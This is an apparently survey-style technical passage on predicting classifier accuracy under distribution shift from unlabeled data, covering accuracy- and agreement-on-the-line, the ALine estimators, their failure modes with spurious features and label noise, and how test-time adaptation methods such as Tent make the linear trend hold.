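Zhou and colleagues measured the alignment of Tent on labeled benchmarks. On shuffled ImageNet-C, the alignment averaged 0.171, and Tent raised accuracy by 14.66 points. On a very strongly correlated version, it was −0.028, and accuracy fell by 12.65 points. The sign of the alignment matched whether accuracy rose or fell, but its size predicted the size of the gain poorly across datasets. CIFAR-10-C had an alignment of only 0.066 and a gain of 22.96 points, while CIFAR-100-C had an alignment of 0.705 and a smaller gain of 14.13 points.

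### What remains possible

The impossibility results concern cases in which nothing rules out an unfavorable label rule. A limit on how much the rule can change helps bound the error of an estimate. The proof by Garg and colleagues uses the average difference between two label rules, which is also the most that any classifier's error can differ between them. If a hospital's pathologists can vouch that they would diagnose at most 5% of patches differently from their colleagues at the old hospital, an error estimate that assumes covariate shift is off by at most 5 percentage points, apart from sampling error, provided that every kind of target patch appears in the source data.

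Unlabeled data can also help choose among models. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) assumes that at least one of several representations of the data works on both source and target, without specifying which. Suppose the candidates for the tissue task are cell shape and stain color. If only shape predicts tumor at the old hospitals, source data alone are enough to choose shape. If both predict it there but the new hospital's colors lie outside the old range, unlabeled slides are enough to reject color. If both predict it there and stay within the old range but disagree about the new patches, choosing between them requires labels.

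Such help can require a lot of data. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the total sample needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of that sample can be unlabeled target data, which is usually much cheaper, and the labeled source sample doesn't need to be larger than usual.

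A few target labels can resolve ambiguities that remain however much unlabeled data is collected. If a model is 90% accurate at hospital A and 10% accurate at hospital B, checking one random prediction identifies the hospital correctly 90% of the time, and taking the majority of three checks does so 97% of the time. Smaller differences in accuracy take more labels to detect. Distinguishing 90% from 85% requires labeling hundreds of random patches, or fewer if the operator knows which patches are in dispute and labels those.

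The theorems also don't establish how often unfavorable pairs of targets occur in practice. Label rules rarely reverse between hospitals, and many real shifts may be similar enough for a label-free estimate to work on most of them. Garg and colleagues propose such an estimator, ATC, in the same paper as their impossibility proof. Its accuracy on past shifts is evidence that it will be accurate on similar ones, but an operator has to judge whether the next shift is similar.

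## Predicting accuracy from agreement between models

Judging whether the next shift resembles past ones is easier if the past shifts share a measurable pattern. One such pattern relates a model's accuracy on the source to its accuracy on the target. Knowing the exact relation would let us predict target accuracy using only source labels, and we can estimate the relation by measuring how often models agree on unlabeled inputs.

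### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on a source test set against its accuracy on a shifted one. On many shifts the points fell close to a single straight line, a pattern known as accuracy-on-the-line. Accuracy on the shifted set was usually lower, but by a predictable amount.

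The line is straightest on the probit scale, which passes each accuracy through $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This sends 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 98% to 2, so a rise from 98% to 99.9% covers about as much distance as a rise from 50% to 84%. If $A_s(h)$ and $A_t(h)$ are the source and target accuracy of model $h$, the pattern is

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_t(h)) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_s(h)) + b,$$

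with the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$ for every model.

The linear fit between source and target accuracy can be very close. $R^2$ was 0.995 for 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on CIFAR-10.1, and 0.990 for 790 models tested on foggy images from CIFAR-10-C. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of source data moved it along the same line. Older theory bounds the gap between source and target accuracy by a distance between the two distributions, but this doesn't explain why target accuracy should track source accuracy so closely even when the drop is large.

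When the pattern holds, the model with the highest source accuracy is also likely to have the highest target accuracy. But fitting the line requires target accuracies, which can't be measured without target labels.

### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, replaced accuracy with agreement, the share of inputs on which two models predict the same class:

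$$G_P(h,h') = \mathbb{P}_{x\sim P}\big(h(x)=h'(x)\big).$$

The true label $y$ doesn't appear in this formula. If two tissue models give the same answer on 870 of 1,000 new patches, their agreement is 87%, whatever the true labels are.

One agreement figure reveals little about accuracy. Two tissue models that are each 90% accurate could agree on 80% of patches, if they never made the same mistake, or on 100%, if they always did. Baek and colleagues' discovery concerns many pairs at once. On shifts where accuracy is on the line, agreement is too, with nearly the same slope and intercept:

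$$\Phi^{-1}(G_t(h,h')) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(G_s(h,h')) + b.$$

Here $G_s$ and $G_t$ are agreement on the source and the target. This second pattern doesn't follow from the first, and Baek and colleagues describe it as an empirical finding they cannot fully explain.

### Turning agreement into an estimate

Their simpler estimator, ALine-S, has four steps.

1. Collect several models trained for the same task, a labeled sample from the source and an unlabeled sample from the target.
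2. Measure each model's source accuracy, and each pair's agreement on both samples.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line through them by least squares. Its slope and intercept are $\hat a$ and $\hat b$.
4. Estimate each model's target accuracy as $\Phi\big(\hat a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_s(h))+\hat b\big)$.

Suppose the fitted slope is 0.76, the intercept is 0 and a model's source accuracy is 94%. On the probit scale 94% is 1.555, and multiplying by 0.76 gives 1.182, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 88.1%.

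ALine-S gives the same estimate to any two models with equal source accuracy, even if one of them disagrees with all the others on the target. ALine-D also uses each model's own target agreements. Let $s_i=\Phi^{-1}(A_s(h_i))$ be the known source accuracy of model $i$ on the probit scale, and let $z_i$ be its unknown target accuracy on the same scale. Averaging the accuracy equation over models $i$ and $j$ and subtracting the agreement equation for that pair cancels $b$ and leaves

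$$\tfrac12(z_i+z_j)=\underbrace{\Phi^{-1}(G_t^{ij})+\hat a\Big(\tfrac12(s_i+s_j)-\Phi^{-1}(G_s^{ij})\Big)}_{c_{ij}}.$$

Everything in $c_{ij}$ is measurable without target labels. With $n$ models there are $n(n-1)/2$ such equations, and ALine-D chooses the $z_i$ that minimize the sum of squared differences between their two sides.

At least three models are necessary. With exactly three, $z_1=c_{12}+c_{13}-c_{23}$, and likewise for the others. If the measured values are $c_{12}=1.10$, $c_{13}=1.05$ and $c_{23}=0.95$, then the $z$ values are 1.20, 1.00 and 0.90, and the estimated accuracies are 88.5%, 84.1% and 81.6%.

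The table compares the two lines on eight shifts and gives each estimator's average error in percentage points. CIFAR-10.2 is another re-creation of the CIFAR-10 test set, and FMoW consists of satellite images from later years than the training data.

| Target | Accuracy line: slope, intercept ($R^2$) | Agreement line: slope, intercept ($R^2$) | ALine-S error | ALine-D error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
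| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 (0.999) | 0.857, −0.205 (0.997) | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 (0.999) | 0.839, −0.226 (0.996) | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 (0.997) | 0.972, −0.274 (0.993) | 2.08 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834, −0.228 (0.995) | 0.870, −0.239 (0.996) | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.762, −0.289 (0.974) | 0.766, −0.266 (0.974) | 1.97 | 1.32 |
| FMoW | 0.952, −0.163 (0.998) | 0.954, −0.121 (0.995) | 1.44 | 1.30 |
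| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 (0.263) | 0.381, 0.075 (0.226) | 8.31 | 5.47 |
| iWildCam | 0.700, −0.037 (0.738) | 0.411, −0.094 (0.424) | 6.01 | 4.95 |

### A check that needs no labels

The last two rows suggest a safeguard. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, neither the accuracies nor the agreements lay near a line. An operator can see the scatter in the agreements without target labels and decide not to trust the estimate. Baek and colleagues called an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 strong and 0.75 or less weak, but they chose these cutoffs only to sort the eight shifts. In their wider tests, the two lines moved apart gradually as $R^2$ fell.

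Passing the check doesn't guarantee a good estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement had an $R^2$ of 0.996, but its line was significantly steeper than the accuracy line. For a model with 94% source accuracy, the agreement line gives a target accuracy of 86.0%, while the accuracy line gives 81.8%. This contradicts Baek and colleagues' summary that the average error is 2 points or less wherever agreement is on the line.

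The check can also pass when the estimate is badly wrong. In the earlier example of two hospitals with the same slides and opposite diagnoses, every pair of models agrees equally often at both, so the agreements lie exactly on a line with slope 1 and intercept 0. ALine-S would then predict that a model with 90% accuracy at the first hospital also has 90% at the second, where its accuracy is actually 10%. The accuracies also lie exactly on a line, but its slope is −1. In place of the missing labels, ALine-S relies on the assumption that the agreement and accuracy lines coincide, but the check tests only whether the agreements lie on a line.

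### Which models to compare

Linear classifiers, random forests and other classical models often follow the same accuracy line as neural networks, but Baek and colleagues found that the agreement line matched this accuracy line only for neural networks. The models used for ALine should therefore be neural networks.

The models don't all have to come from separate training runs. Baek and colleagues compared copies of one network saved at intervals during its training. ALine-D's average error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2, which is somewhat worse than with independently trained models, but the copies required far less training.

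Pretraining can change the line that relates models' source accuracy to their target accuracy. On iWildCam, Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10.2, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the usual line, but networks trained only on ImageNet lay above it, closer to equal source and target accuracy. Fitting one line to a mix of such groups could hide the linear trend within each group.

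Developers pretrain foundation models on very large datasets and then fine-tune them briefly for a task. Fine-tuned copies of one model start from the same weights, so they may remain too similar for their disagreements to be informative. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that, among ways of varying a single model, only random starting values for the head (the final layer) reliably put agreement on the line across vision and language tasks. Sets of foundation models pretrained on different data and fine-tuned for the same task could also work. An operator with one pretrained model can therefore still use ALine, but has to fine-tune several copies whose heads start from different random values.

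### When the accuracy line is exact

A small model shows what kind of shift produces a line. Suppose two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, are equally common, and the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. This score has mean $y\,\theta^\top\mu$ and variance $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$, so the probability that it has the right sign is

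$$A_s(\theta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right).$$

Now let the shift multiply the class means by $\alpha$ and the covariance by $\gamma^2$. The numerator grows by a factor of $\alpha$ and the denominator by a factor of $\gamma$, so

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_t(\theta))=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_s(\theta)).$$

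Every linear classifier lies exactly on the line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$ and intercept 0, however well it was trained. The earlier slope of 0.76 could come from class means that shrink by 24% while the spread stays the same.

This is the form in which Kim and colleagues restate a theorem by Miller and colleagues. The original assumes the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction but also lets the class mean move by a distance $\beta$ in a random direction. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier then departs from the line on the probit scale by at most

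$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. If $\beta/(\gamma\sigma)=0.5$, the limit at 95% probability is 0.14 in 100 dimensions and 0.004 in 100,000. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed classifier, so it hardly affects the score.

That argument requires the direction to be independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows the models can choose a direction that reduces some models' accuracy far more than others'. Pretraining data may also contain information about the shift, which would explain why some pretrained networks don't fall on the usual line.

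The linear relation between source and target accuracy fails when the class mean rotates. Suppose one tissue classifier uses only cell shape and another uses only color. In the source data, both features have a class mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so both classifiers are 93% accurate. If the mean rotates 30 degrees toward shape and keeps its length, it becomes 2.05 for shape and 0.55 for color. The shape classifier is then 98% accurate and the color classifier 71%, so no function of source accuracy alone can predict both.

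Changing the covariance by more than a scale factor also breaks the line. Suppose the shape feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the color feature has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both classifiers are again 93% accurate. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each feature lowers the shape classifier's accuracy to 91% and the color classifier's to 75%. The color classifier loses more because the noise is large compared with the variation in color. If the noise instead doubled each feature's variance, both would fall to 86% and the line would still hold.

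Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10. Images vary much more in some directions than in others, but ordinary Gaussian noise has the same variance in every direction. With that noise, the accuracy line had an $R^2$ of only 0.44. With noise that had the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. The theory is therefore right about one cause of the failure, even though real images aren't normally distributed and the networks aren't linear.

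The label-free check would catch this failure. Kim and colleagues measured an $R^2$ of 0.39 for accuracy and 0.18 for agreement among unadapted networks on CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise.

### Why the intercepts can differ

The Gaussian theorem covers accuracy but not agreement. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) studies agreement in random features models, which are two-layer networks where the first layer's weights stay at their random starting values and only the second layer is trained. These models predict a number instead of a class, so risk is the average squared error and disagreement is the average squared difference between two models' outputs. Neither is on the probit scale.

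Lee and colleagues studied models trained on the same data but with different random first layers. They proved that if the first layer is wide enough and training uses no regularization, the models' average disagreement on target, $D_t$, is proportional to their average disagreement on source, $D_s$. The slope $a$ in $D_t=aD_s$ is the same at every such width, and it depends on the activation function and on the covariances of the source and target inputs.

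The risk $E$ of such a model, averaged over the random first layers, equals half the disagreement plus the squared error of the average prediction. In this setting the second part, $r$, doesn't depend on the width, so

$$E_s=\tfrac12D_s+r_s,\qquad E_t=\tfrac12D_t+r_t,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad E_t=aE_s+(r_t-a\,r_s).$$

The risk and disagreement lines have the same slope, but only the risk line has an intercept. The intercept comes from errors that the models share, which don't count as disagreement. If the earlier classification example had a true intercept of −0.2 for accuracy and 0 for agreement, the model's target accuracy would be 83.7%, but ALine-S would still estimate 88.1%.

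Baek and colleagues found that the intercepts matched closely on most of the shifts they tested. Neural networks may therefore produce closer matches than this theory guarantees, but no one has proved that they must.

The result also depends on how the models differ. With regularization, the line is only approximate. There is no line if the first layer is too narrow, or if two models share a first layer and differ only in their training samples. The last case loosely parallels what happens with fine-tuned copies of a foundation model, which also share most of their weights.

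### Tissue slides

On Camelyon17, the check can work for one type of model and fail for another. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The scatter remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs, so chance variation between runs doesn't fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't help. Strong data augmentation, which trains the network on heavily altered copies of each image, reduced the scatter but didn't eliminate it.

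One possible cause is that patches from the same slide or hospital resemble each other, so a large test set contains fewer independent examples than its size suggests. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few images, and target accuracy varied much more.

The check worked for the neural networks in Baek and colleagues' study, because agreement on Camelyon17 was as scattered as accuracy. But when Lee and colleagues trained random features models on data from one of the hospitals and tested them on data from another, disagreement lay on a line while risk showed no clear trend, so an operator relying on the check would have accepted an unfounded estimate.

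Lee and colleagues attribute the mismatch to conditional shift, which doesn't affect disagreement because disagreement doesn't depend on the labels. Conditional shift is probably not the whole explanation. In the equations above, new labels would change only $r_t$, which moves the risk line without bending it. Lee and colleagues also saw the mismatch on foggy images from Tiny ImageNet-C, where the corruption doesn't change the labels.

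### Shared shortcuts and curved relations

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means. If most cats in the training photographs are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, a model can do well by recognizing the background. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied what happens when unusual cases, such as indoor dogs, become more common. They trained 500 models per dataset on data with, for example, 90% typical and 10% unusual images, then tested them on an even mix.

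Suppose one model is right on 95% of typical images and 50% of unusual ones, and another is right on 97% and 35%. On the source data, where 90% of images are typical, they score 90.5% and 90.8%. On an even mix of typical and unusual images, they score 72.5% and 66%. The second model relies more on the background, which makes it slightly more accurate on the source data but much less accurate on the even mix.

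In the experiments, models' accuracy on unusual images closely followed a curve when plotted against their accuracy on typical images. On the probit scale, the curve became a straight line for three datasets without spurious features, consistent with earlier work, but stayed curved for three datasets with them. When Liang and colleagues strengthened the spurious correlation while keeping the number of training images at 10,000, the curvature increased.

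On the datasets with spurious features, agreement also followed a curve, but it was higher than the curve for accuracy. For example, two models that both label every indoor dog a cat agree perfectly on those images even though both are wrong. An accuracy estimate based on agreement would therefore be systematically too high, which is a dangerous kind of error.

Someone looking at the plot would probably notice a strong curve, but an $R^2$ threshold could miss a gentle one. For example, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced points on the curve $y=x^2$ between 1 and 2 has an $R^2$ of 0.993. Even a careful look at the agreements wouldn't show that they are all higher than the accuracies.

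### When better models do worse

Spurious features can also make target accuracy fall as source accuracy rises if the training labels contain errors. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. They colored the digits so that color was correlated with the label, changed some labels at random, and trained until the networks fit every training example, including the mislabeled ones. On test images where color was less informative, networks with higher source accuracy had higher target accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower target accuracy when more were wrong.

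More than 400 networks trained on satellite images showed the same reversal when the region was correlated with the label and the label noise probability was 0.5. The slope was positive when the labels were clean or when the networks did not fit all the noisy labels, though the relation was weaker in the second case.

To memorize wrong labels, a model has to use features that are irrelevant to the task, and the shift can then act through them. Sanyal and colleagues proved a bound for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses $k$ irrelevant features with weights of size between $\tau$ and $M$, and the shift in those features lowers its score by an average of at least $\gamma$ per unit of weight. If the shift in each feature is independent with spread $\sigma$, and no positive score on source data exceeds $C\le k\tau\gamma$, then the shift turns a positive prediction negative with probability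 at least

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

With $\tau=M=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\sigma=1$ and $C=1$, this is 71% for 40 irrelevant features and more than 99.9% for 100. More data doesn't necessarily help, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorize. In a linear simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy.

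The linearity check is unreliable when accuracy slopes downward, because $R^2$ ignores the sign of the slope. If agreement also sloped downward, ALine would use the right slope and its estimate could still be good, but if agreement sloped upward, ALine would rank the models in the wrong order. Baek and colleagues left negative correlations for future study. Models that share a shortcut tend to agree, which is a reason to be cautious about trusting agreement in this case.

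### Whether the benchmarks are representative

The strongest evidence for both lines comes from public benchmarks, which may contain too few harmful shifts of this kind. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that accuracy-on-the-line is an artifact of target sets in which the spurious correlations don't change in a way that hurts the model. A Stanford HAI article on the paper gives the example of a model that learns to recognize cows by the grass around them. If the cows in the target set also stand on grass, the test won't expose the shortcut, and models that use it may look robust.

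*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* reports that benchmarks in which spurious correlations reverse don't show a strong positive linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. A high $R^2$ on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2 is therefore good evidence about re-created test sets, but weaker evidence about a hospital where a shortcut learned in training no longer works.

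A line for the whole target can also hide groups of examples on which the linear relationship does not hold. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a search method called OODSelect to find such groups in widely used benchmarks. A method that searches for failures may find some by chance, but the examples in each group also share a recognizable meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

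Suppose a better tissue model gains 2 points of accuracy on 90% of patches and loses 10 points on the remaining 10%, which come from an older scanner. Its overall accuracy still rises by 0.8 points, so the pooled results look normal. An operator who knows which scanner produced each patch could measure agreement separately for the two groups without labels. That would reveal the problem only if agreement on the older scanner's patches also departed from the line.

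## Why adaptation can make the line hold

ALine fails on shifts such as Camelyon17 and CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise, where the points for unadapted networks are scattered. When Kim and colleagues adapted every network to the target before plotting the same quantities, the points fell close to a line on both shifts.

The tests cover nine shifts: CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C (all at the highest severity), CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2, FMoW, Camelyon17, iWildCam, and ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet's objects in paintings, cartoons and sketches. The seven adaptation methods are BN-Adapt, Tent, ETA, SHOT, SAR, Test-Time Training and ConjPL, which trains on pseudo-labels. The pool contained over 40 network architectures according to the paper's introduction, and over 30 according to its description of the experiments.

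The table gives $R^2$ for the four shifts that the paper singles out for their weak lines before adaptation.

| Target | Agreement, before | Agreement, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet-C, shot noise | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| iWildCam | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

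On iWildCam, agreement after adaptation is still weak by the 0.75 cutoff that Baek and colleagues used. The Camelyon17 result is more impressive, but its target data come from only ten slides at one hospital.

These values also depend on which models are in the pool. In a second plot of Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues give an $R^2$ of 0.15 for agreement and 0.00 for accuracy before adaptation, and 0.94 for both after Tent. $R^2$ compares the scatter around the line with the total spread of the points, so for the same scatter, a wider range of accuracies raises it. When Kim and colleagues adapted one network with many settings, some of them ruined the model, and accuracies ran from roughly 10% to 90%. Over such a range, errors of a few percentage points hardly lower $R^2$.

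Where a line already existed, adaptation usually preserved it. On ImageNetV2, $R^2$ stayed at about 0.98 or above. But on foggy CIFAR-100-C images, Tent lowered the $R^2$ for accuracy from 0.92 to 0.50. The $R^2$ for agreement also fell, from 0.95 to 0.74, so an operator could have noticed the problem without labels.

### Source accuracy of a model that keeps changing

ALine requires each model's accuracy on source data, but an adapted model changes with every batch. Kim and colleagues therefore run source data alongside the target stream.

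1. Update the model on the next unlabeled target batch.
2. Use the updated model to predict both that target batch and a batch of source data.
3. Store both sets of predictions, and continue from the updated parameters.
4. At the end, compare the stored source predictions with their labels to get source accuracy, and compare the stored predictions of different models to get agreement on each distribution.

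The gradient step does not use the source batch. Source accuracy is an average over all versions of the model. If a tissue model scores 94% on source patches during the first half of the stream and 84% during the second, its source accuracy is 89%, although the current version scores 84%. The target estimate is also an average over the stream, so it can be too optimistic about a model that has recently begun to fail.

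With this procedure, source labels can reveal collapse, because a model that classifies every patch as healthy is wrong on every source patch that contains tumor.

Other failures can go undetected. If a target batch contains only tumor patches, normalization can degrade its predictions even though the same parameters work well on a balanced source batch. Kim and colleagues also did not vary the order in which data arrived, and Jhawar and Wang found that this order can change which method is best.

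### Reducing a shift to a change of scale

Miller and colleagues proved that the accuracy line is exact when a shift only rescales the class means and covariances. Other changes can affect some models much more than others, so adaptation might restore the line by removing those changes.

Of the two tissue classifiers described earlier, one uses only cell shape and the other only color. Both are 93% accurate on source data, where each feature averages 1.5 for tumor and −1.5 for healthy tissue, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. At the new hospital, a slight blur shrinks these averages to 1.2 and −1.2, and a different stain adds 1 to the color feature of every patch. The shape classifier's accuracy falls to 88%. The color classifier's accuracy falls to 78%, because it now mistakes 42% of healthy patches for tumor.

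If half of the new patches contain tumor, BN-Adapt can estimate the extra 1 from the average color and subtract it. Both classifiers are then 88% accurate and lie on a line with slope 0.8. They are still less accurate than on source data because adaptation hasn't undone the blur.

To look for this pattern in real networks, Kim and colleagues examined the features entering the final linear layer. They measured the cosine similarity between source and target class means, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the tissue example, the similarity for the healthy class is 0.81 before recentering and 1 afterwards. Kim and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare the shapes of the covariance matrices.

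On CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise, the average similarity of the class means rose from 0.69 without adaptation to 0.99 with BN-Adapt, and that of the covariances rose from 0.75 to 0.97. Tent produced almost the same values. The noise changes the shape of the covariance in the original images, so the adapted networks must be compensating for much of that change in their features.

The theorem also predicts the slope of the accuracy line from how much the class means and covariances change in size. The predicted slope was 0.751 for BN-Adapt and 0.753 for Tent, and the observed slopes were 0.758 and 0.778. The largest difference, 0.782 predicted against 0.838 observed, occurred when Kim and colleagues varied how long the source model had trained before adaptation.

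### Why this is not a proof

The match between predicted and observed slopes is good evidence for the explanation, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a complete theoretical justification. They measured alignment and slopes only on Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, so we don't know whether the same thing happens on tissue slides.

The unrounded average cosine similarity for BN-Adapt, 0.988, also leaves room for error, because it corresponds to an angle of about 9 degrees. In the tissue example, the shape and color classifiers were both 93% accurate on source data, but rotating the source class means by 9 degrees toward shape would raise the shape classifier's accuracy to 96% and lower the color classifier's to 89%. Real networks trained on the same images probably rely on more similar features, so they would be less sensitive to a small rotation.

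The theorem also doesn't explain why different network architectures should share one line. It concerns many linear classifiers using the same features, whereas each architecture produces its own features, so it could place each network on a separate line through the origin. Across architectures, the predicted slope for BN-Adapt had a standard deviation of 0.075. For a network with 94% source accuracy, a slope one standard deviation below the average would give a target accuracy of 85%, and one standard deviation above would give 90%. The actual accuracies lay much closer to a single line than this variation would suggest. Either the measured slopes are noisy or something else helps keep the networks close to one line.

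The theorem also does not cover agreement. Kim and colleagues' estimation errors on ImageNet-C cast doubt on their claim that the agreement and accuracy lines always had matching slopes and intercepts in their tests.

Target accuracy can also be low when the line is tight. If the slope is 0.3 and the intercept is 0, a model with 94% source accuracy has 68% target accuracy, even though it lies exactly on the line. On ImageNet-C's shot noise, source and target accuracy still differed by about 40 percentage points after adaptation produced an almost perfect line. Adaptation can therefore make accuracy much easier to predict without making the model good enough to use.

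### How accurate the estimates are

The table gives ALine-D's average error in percentage points for networks with different architectures. Kim and colleagues give no results for BN-Adapt on the last two datasets.

| Target | No adaptation | BN-Adapt | Tent | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5.87 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 7.22 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-C | 5.95 | 6.09 | 4.57 | 3.72 |
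| Camelyon17 | 13.46 | — | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| iWildCam | 2.82 | — | 2.96 | 2.82 |

The estimates improved greatly on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and Camelyon17. On ImageNet-C, BN-Adapt made the estimate slightly worse, although it lowered the networks' average error rate from 80.41% to 69.05%. On iWildCam, adaptation didn't improve ALine-D, but the error of the simpler ALine-S fell from 3.53 points to 2.59 with Tent and 2.14 with ETA.

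On ImageNet-C, as on CIFAR-10.2, a tight line did not ensure a good estimate. After Tent, the $R^2$ was at least 0.95 for agreement and at least 0.92 for accuracy on all 15 corruptions, yet ALine-D's estimates were off by an average of 4.57 points. Scatter around the lines may explain some of this error, but the agreement and accuracy lines probably also lay some distance apart.

The paper gives two figures for ALine's error on CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise before adaptation, 11.99 points in its introduction and 10.76 in its results section. Both sections give 2.34 points after adaptation with Tent. The paper's table of errors averages over all the corruptions, so it doesn't settle which figure is right. *Reliable Test-Time Adaptation via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported 14.22 points before adaptation and 1.51 after. By any of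 these figures, the error fell by a factor of more than four.

For Camelyon17, the text of the later paper describes a fall from 12.88 to 1.42 points, but the first figure is from ALine-S and the second is from ALine-D. With ETA, ALine-D improved from 13.46 to 1.42 and ALine-S from 12.88 to 2.24.

An accuracy estimate can also help correct a model's confidence. The earlier version of the paper divides all of a model's logits by a number $\tau$, called the temperature, chosen so that average confidence equals estimated accuracy:

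$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t}\left[\max_c\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f(x)}{\tau}\right)_c\right]=\widehat{A}_t.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of logits and $\widehat{A}_t$ is ALine's accuracy estimate. If Tent has pushed a tissue model's average confidence to 95% but ALine estimates 86% accuracy, a temperature above 1 can lower the average confidence to 86% without changing the predicted classes. This corrects the average confidence but doesn't identify which predictions are wrong, and any error in the estimate carries over to the confidence.

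### Predicting whether adaptation helped

An operator can judge whether adaptation helped by estimating accuracy with and without it and taking the difference. Kim and colleagues did this in the earlier version of the paper. The table gives their results for Tent in percentage points.

| Target | Actual change in accuracy | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | +25.79 | +14.64 |
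| CIFAR-100-C, brightness | +6.79 | +8.24 |
| ImageNet-R | +6.19 | +2.52 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | +4.09 | +4.45 |
| FMoW | +0.37 | +1.03 |
| ImageNetV2 | −1.18 | −3.42 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | −1.80 | −1.65 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | −2.10 | −1.68 |

With SHOT, ETA and SAR included, there were 32 comparisons, and the estimate had the right sign in all of them. It predicted the harm from all four methods on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNetV2. The largest loss was ETA's on ImageNetV2, at 10.34 points, compared with an estimate of 12.60.

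This is the most practically useful result in either version, but the estimated signs are less reliable than their perfect record suggests. On ImageNetV2, the estimated change was about 2.2 points too low for every method. The error probably comes from the estimate for the unadapted models, which are the baseline for every comparison. If a method had gained 2 points on ImageNetV2, the same error would have made it look slightly harmful.

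ALine-D's estimates are more reliable for detecting large effects. On Camelyon17, Tent lowered the average error rate from 34.07% to 14.37%, a gain of 19.7 points. ALine-D's average estimation errors before and after adaptation add up to 15.7 points, so errors of typical size would still leave a visible improvement even if both understated the gain.

### Tuning without target labels

An operator can also use the line to help choose a learning rate, a batch size or an adaptation method. Kim and colleagues use source accuracy to choose the settings and estimated target accuracy to choose the method.

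1. Adapt copies of the model using the same method with different settings. For CIFAR-10-C, the candidates included ten learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.5, nine batch sizes from 1 to 256, and one to five update steps per batch.
2. Measure each copy's source accuracy during adaptation and keep the best copy. If all the copies lie on one rising line, it also has the highest target accuracy.
3. Estimate the target accuracy of that copy with ALine.
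4. Repeat this for each adaptation method and choose the method with the highest estimate.

Source accuracy isn't enough for the last step because each method has its own line. A method with slightly lower source accuracy could do better on the target if its line is higher.

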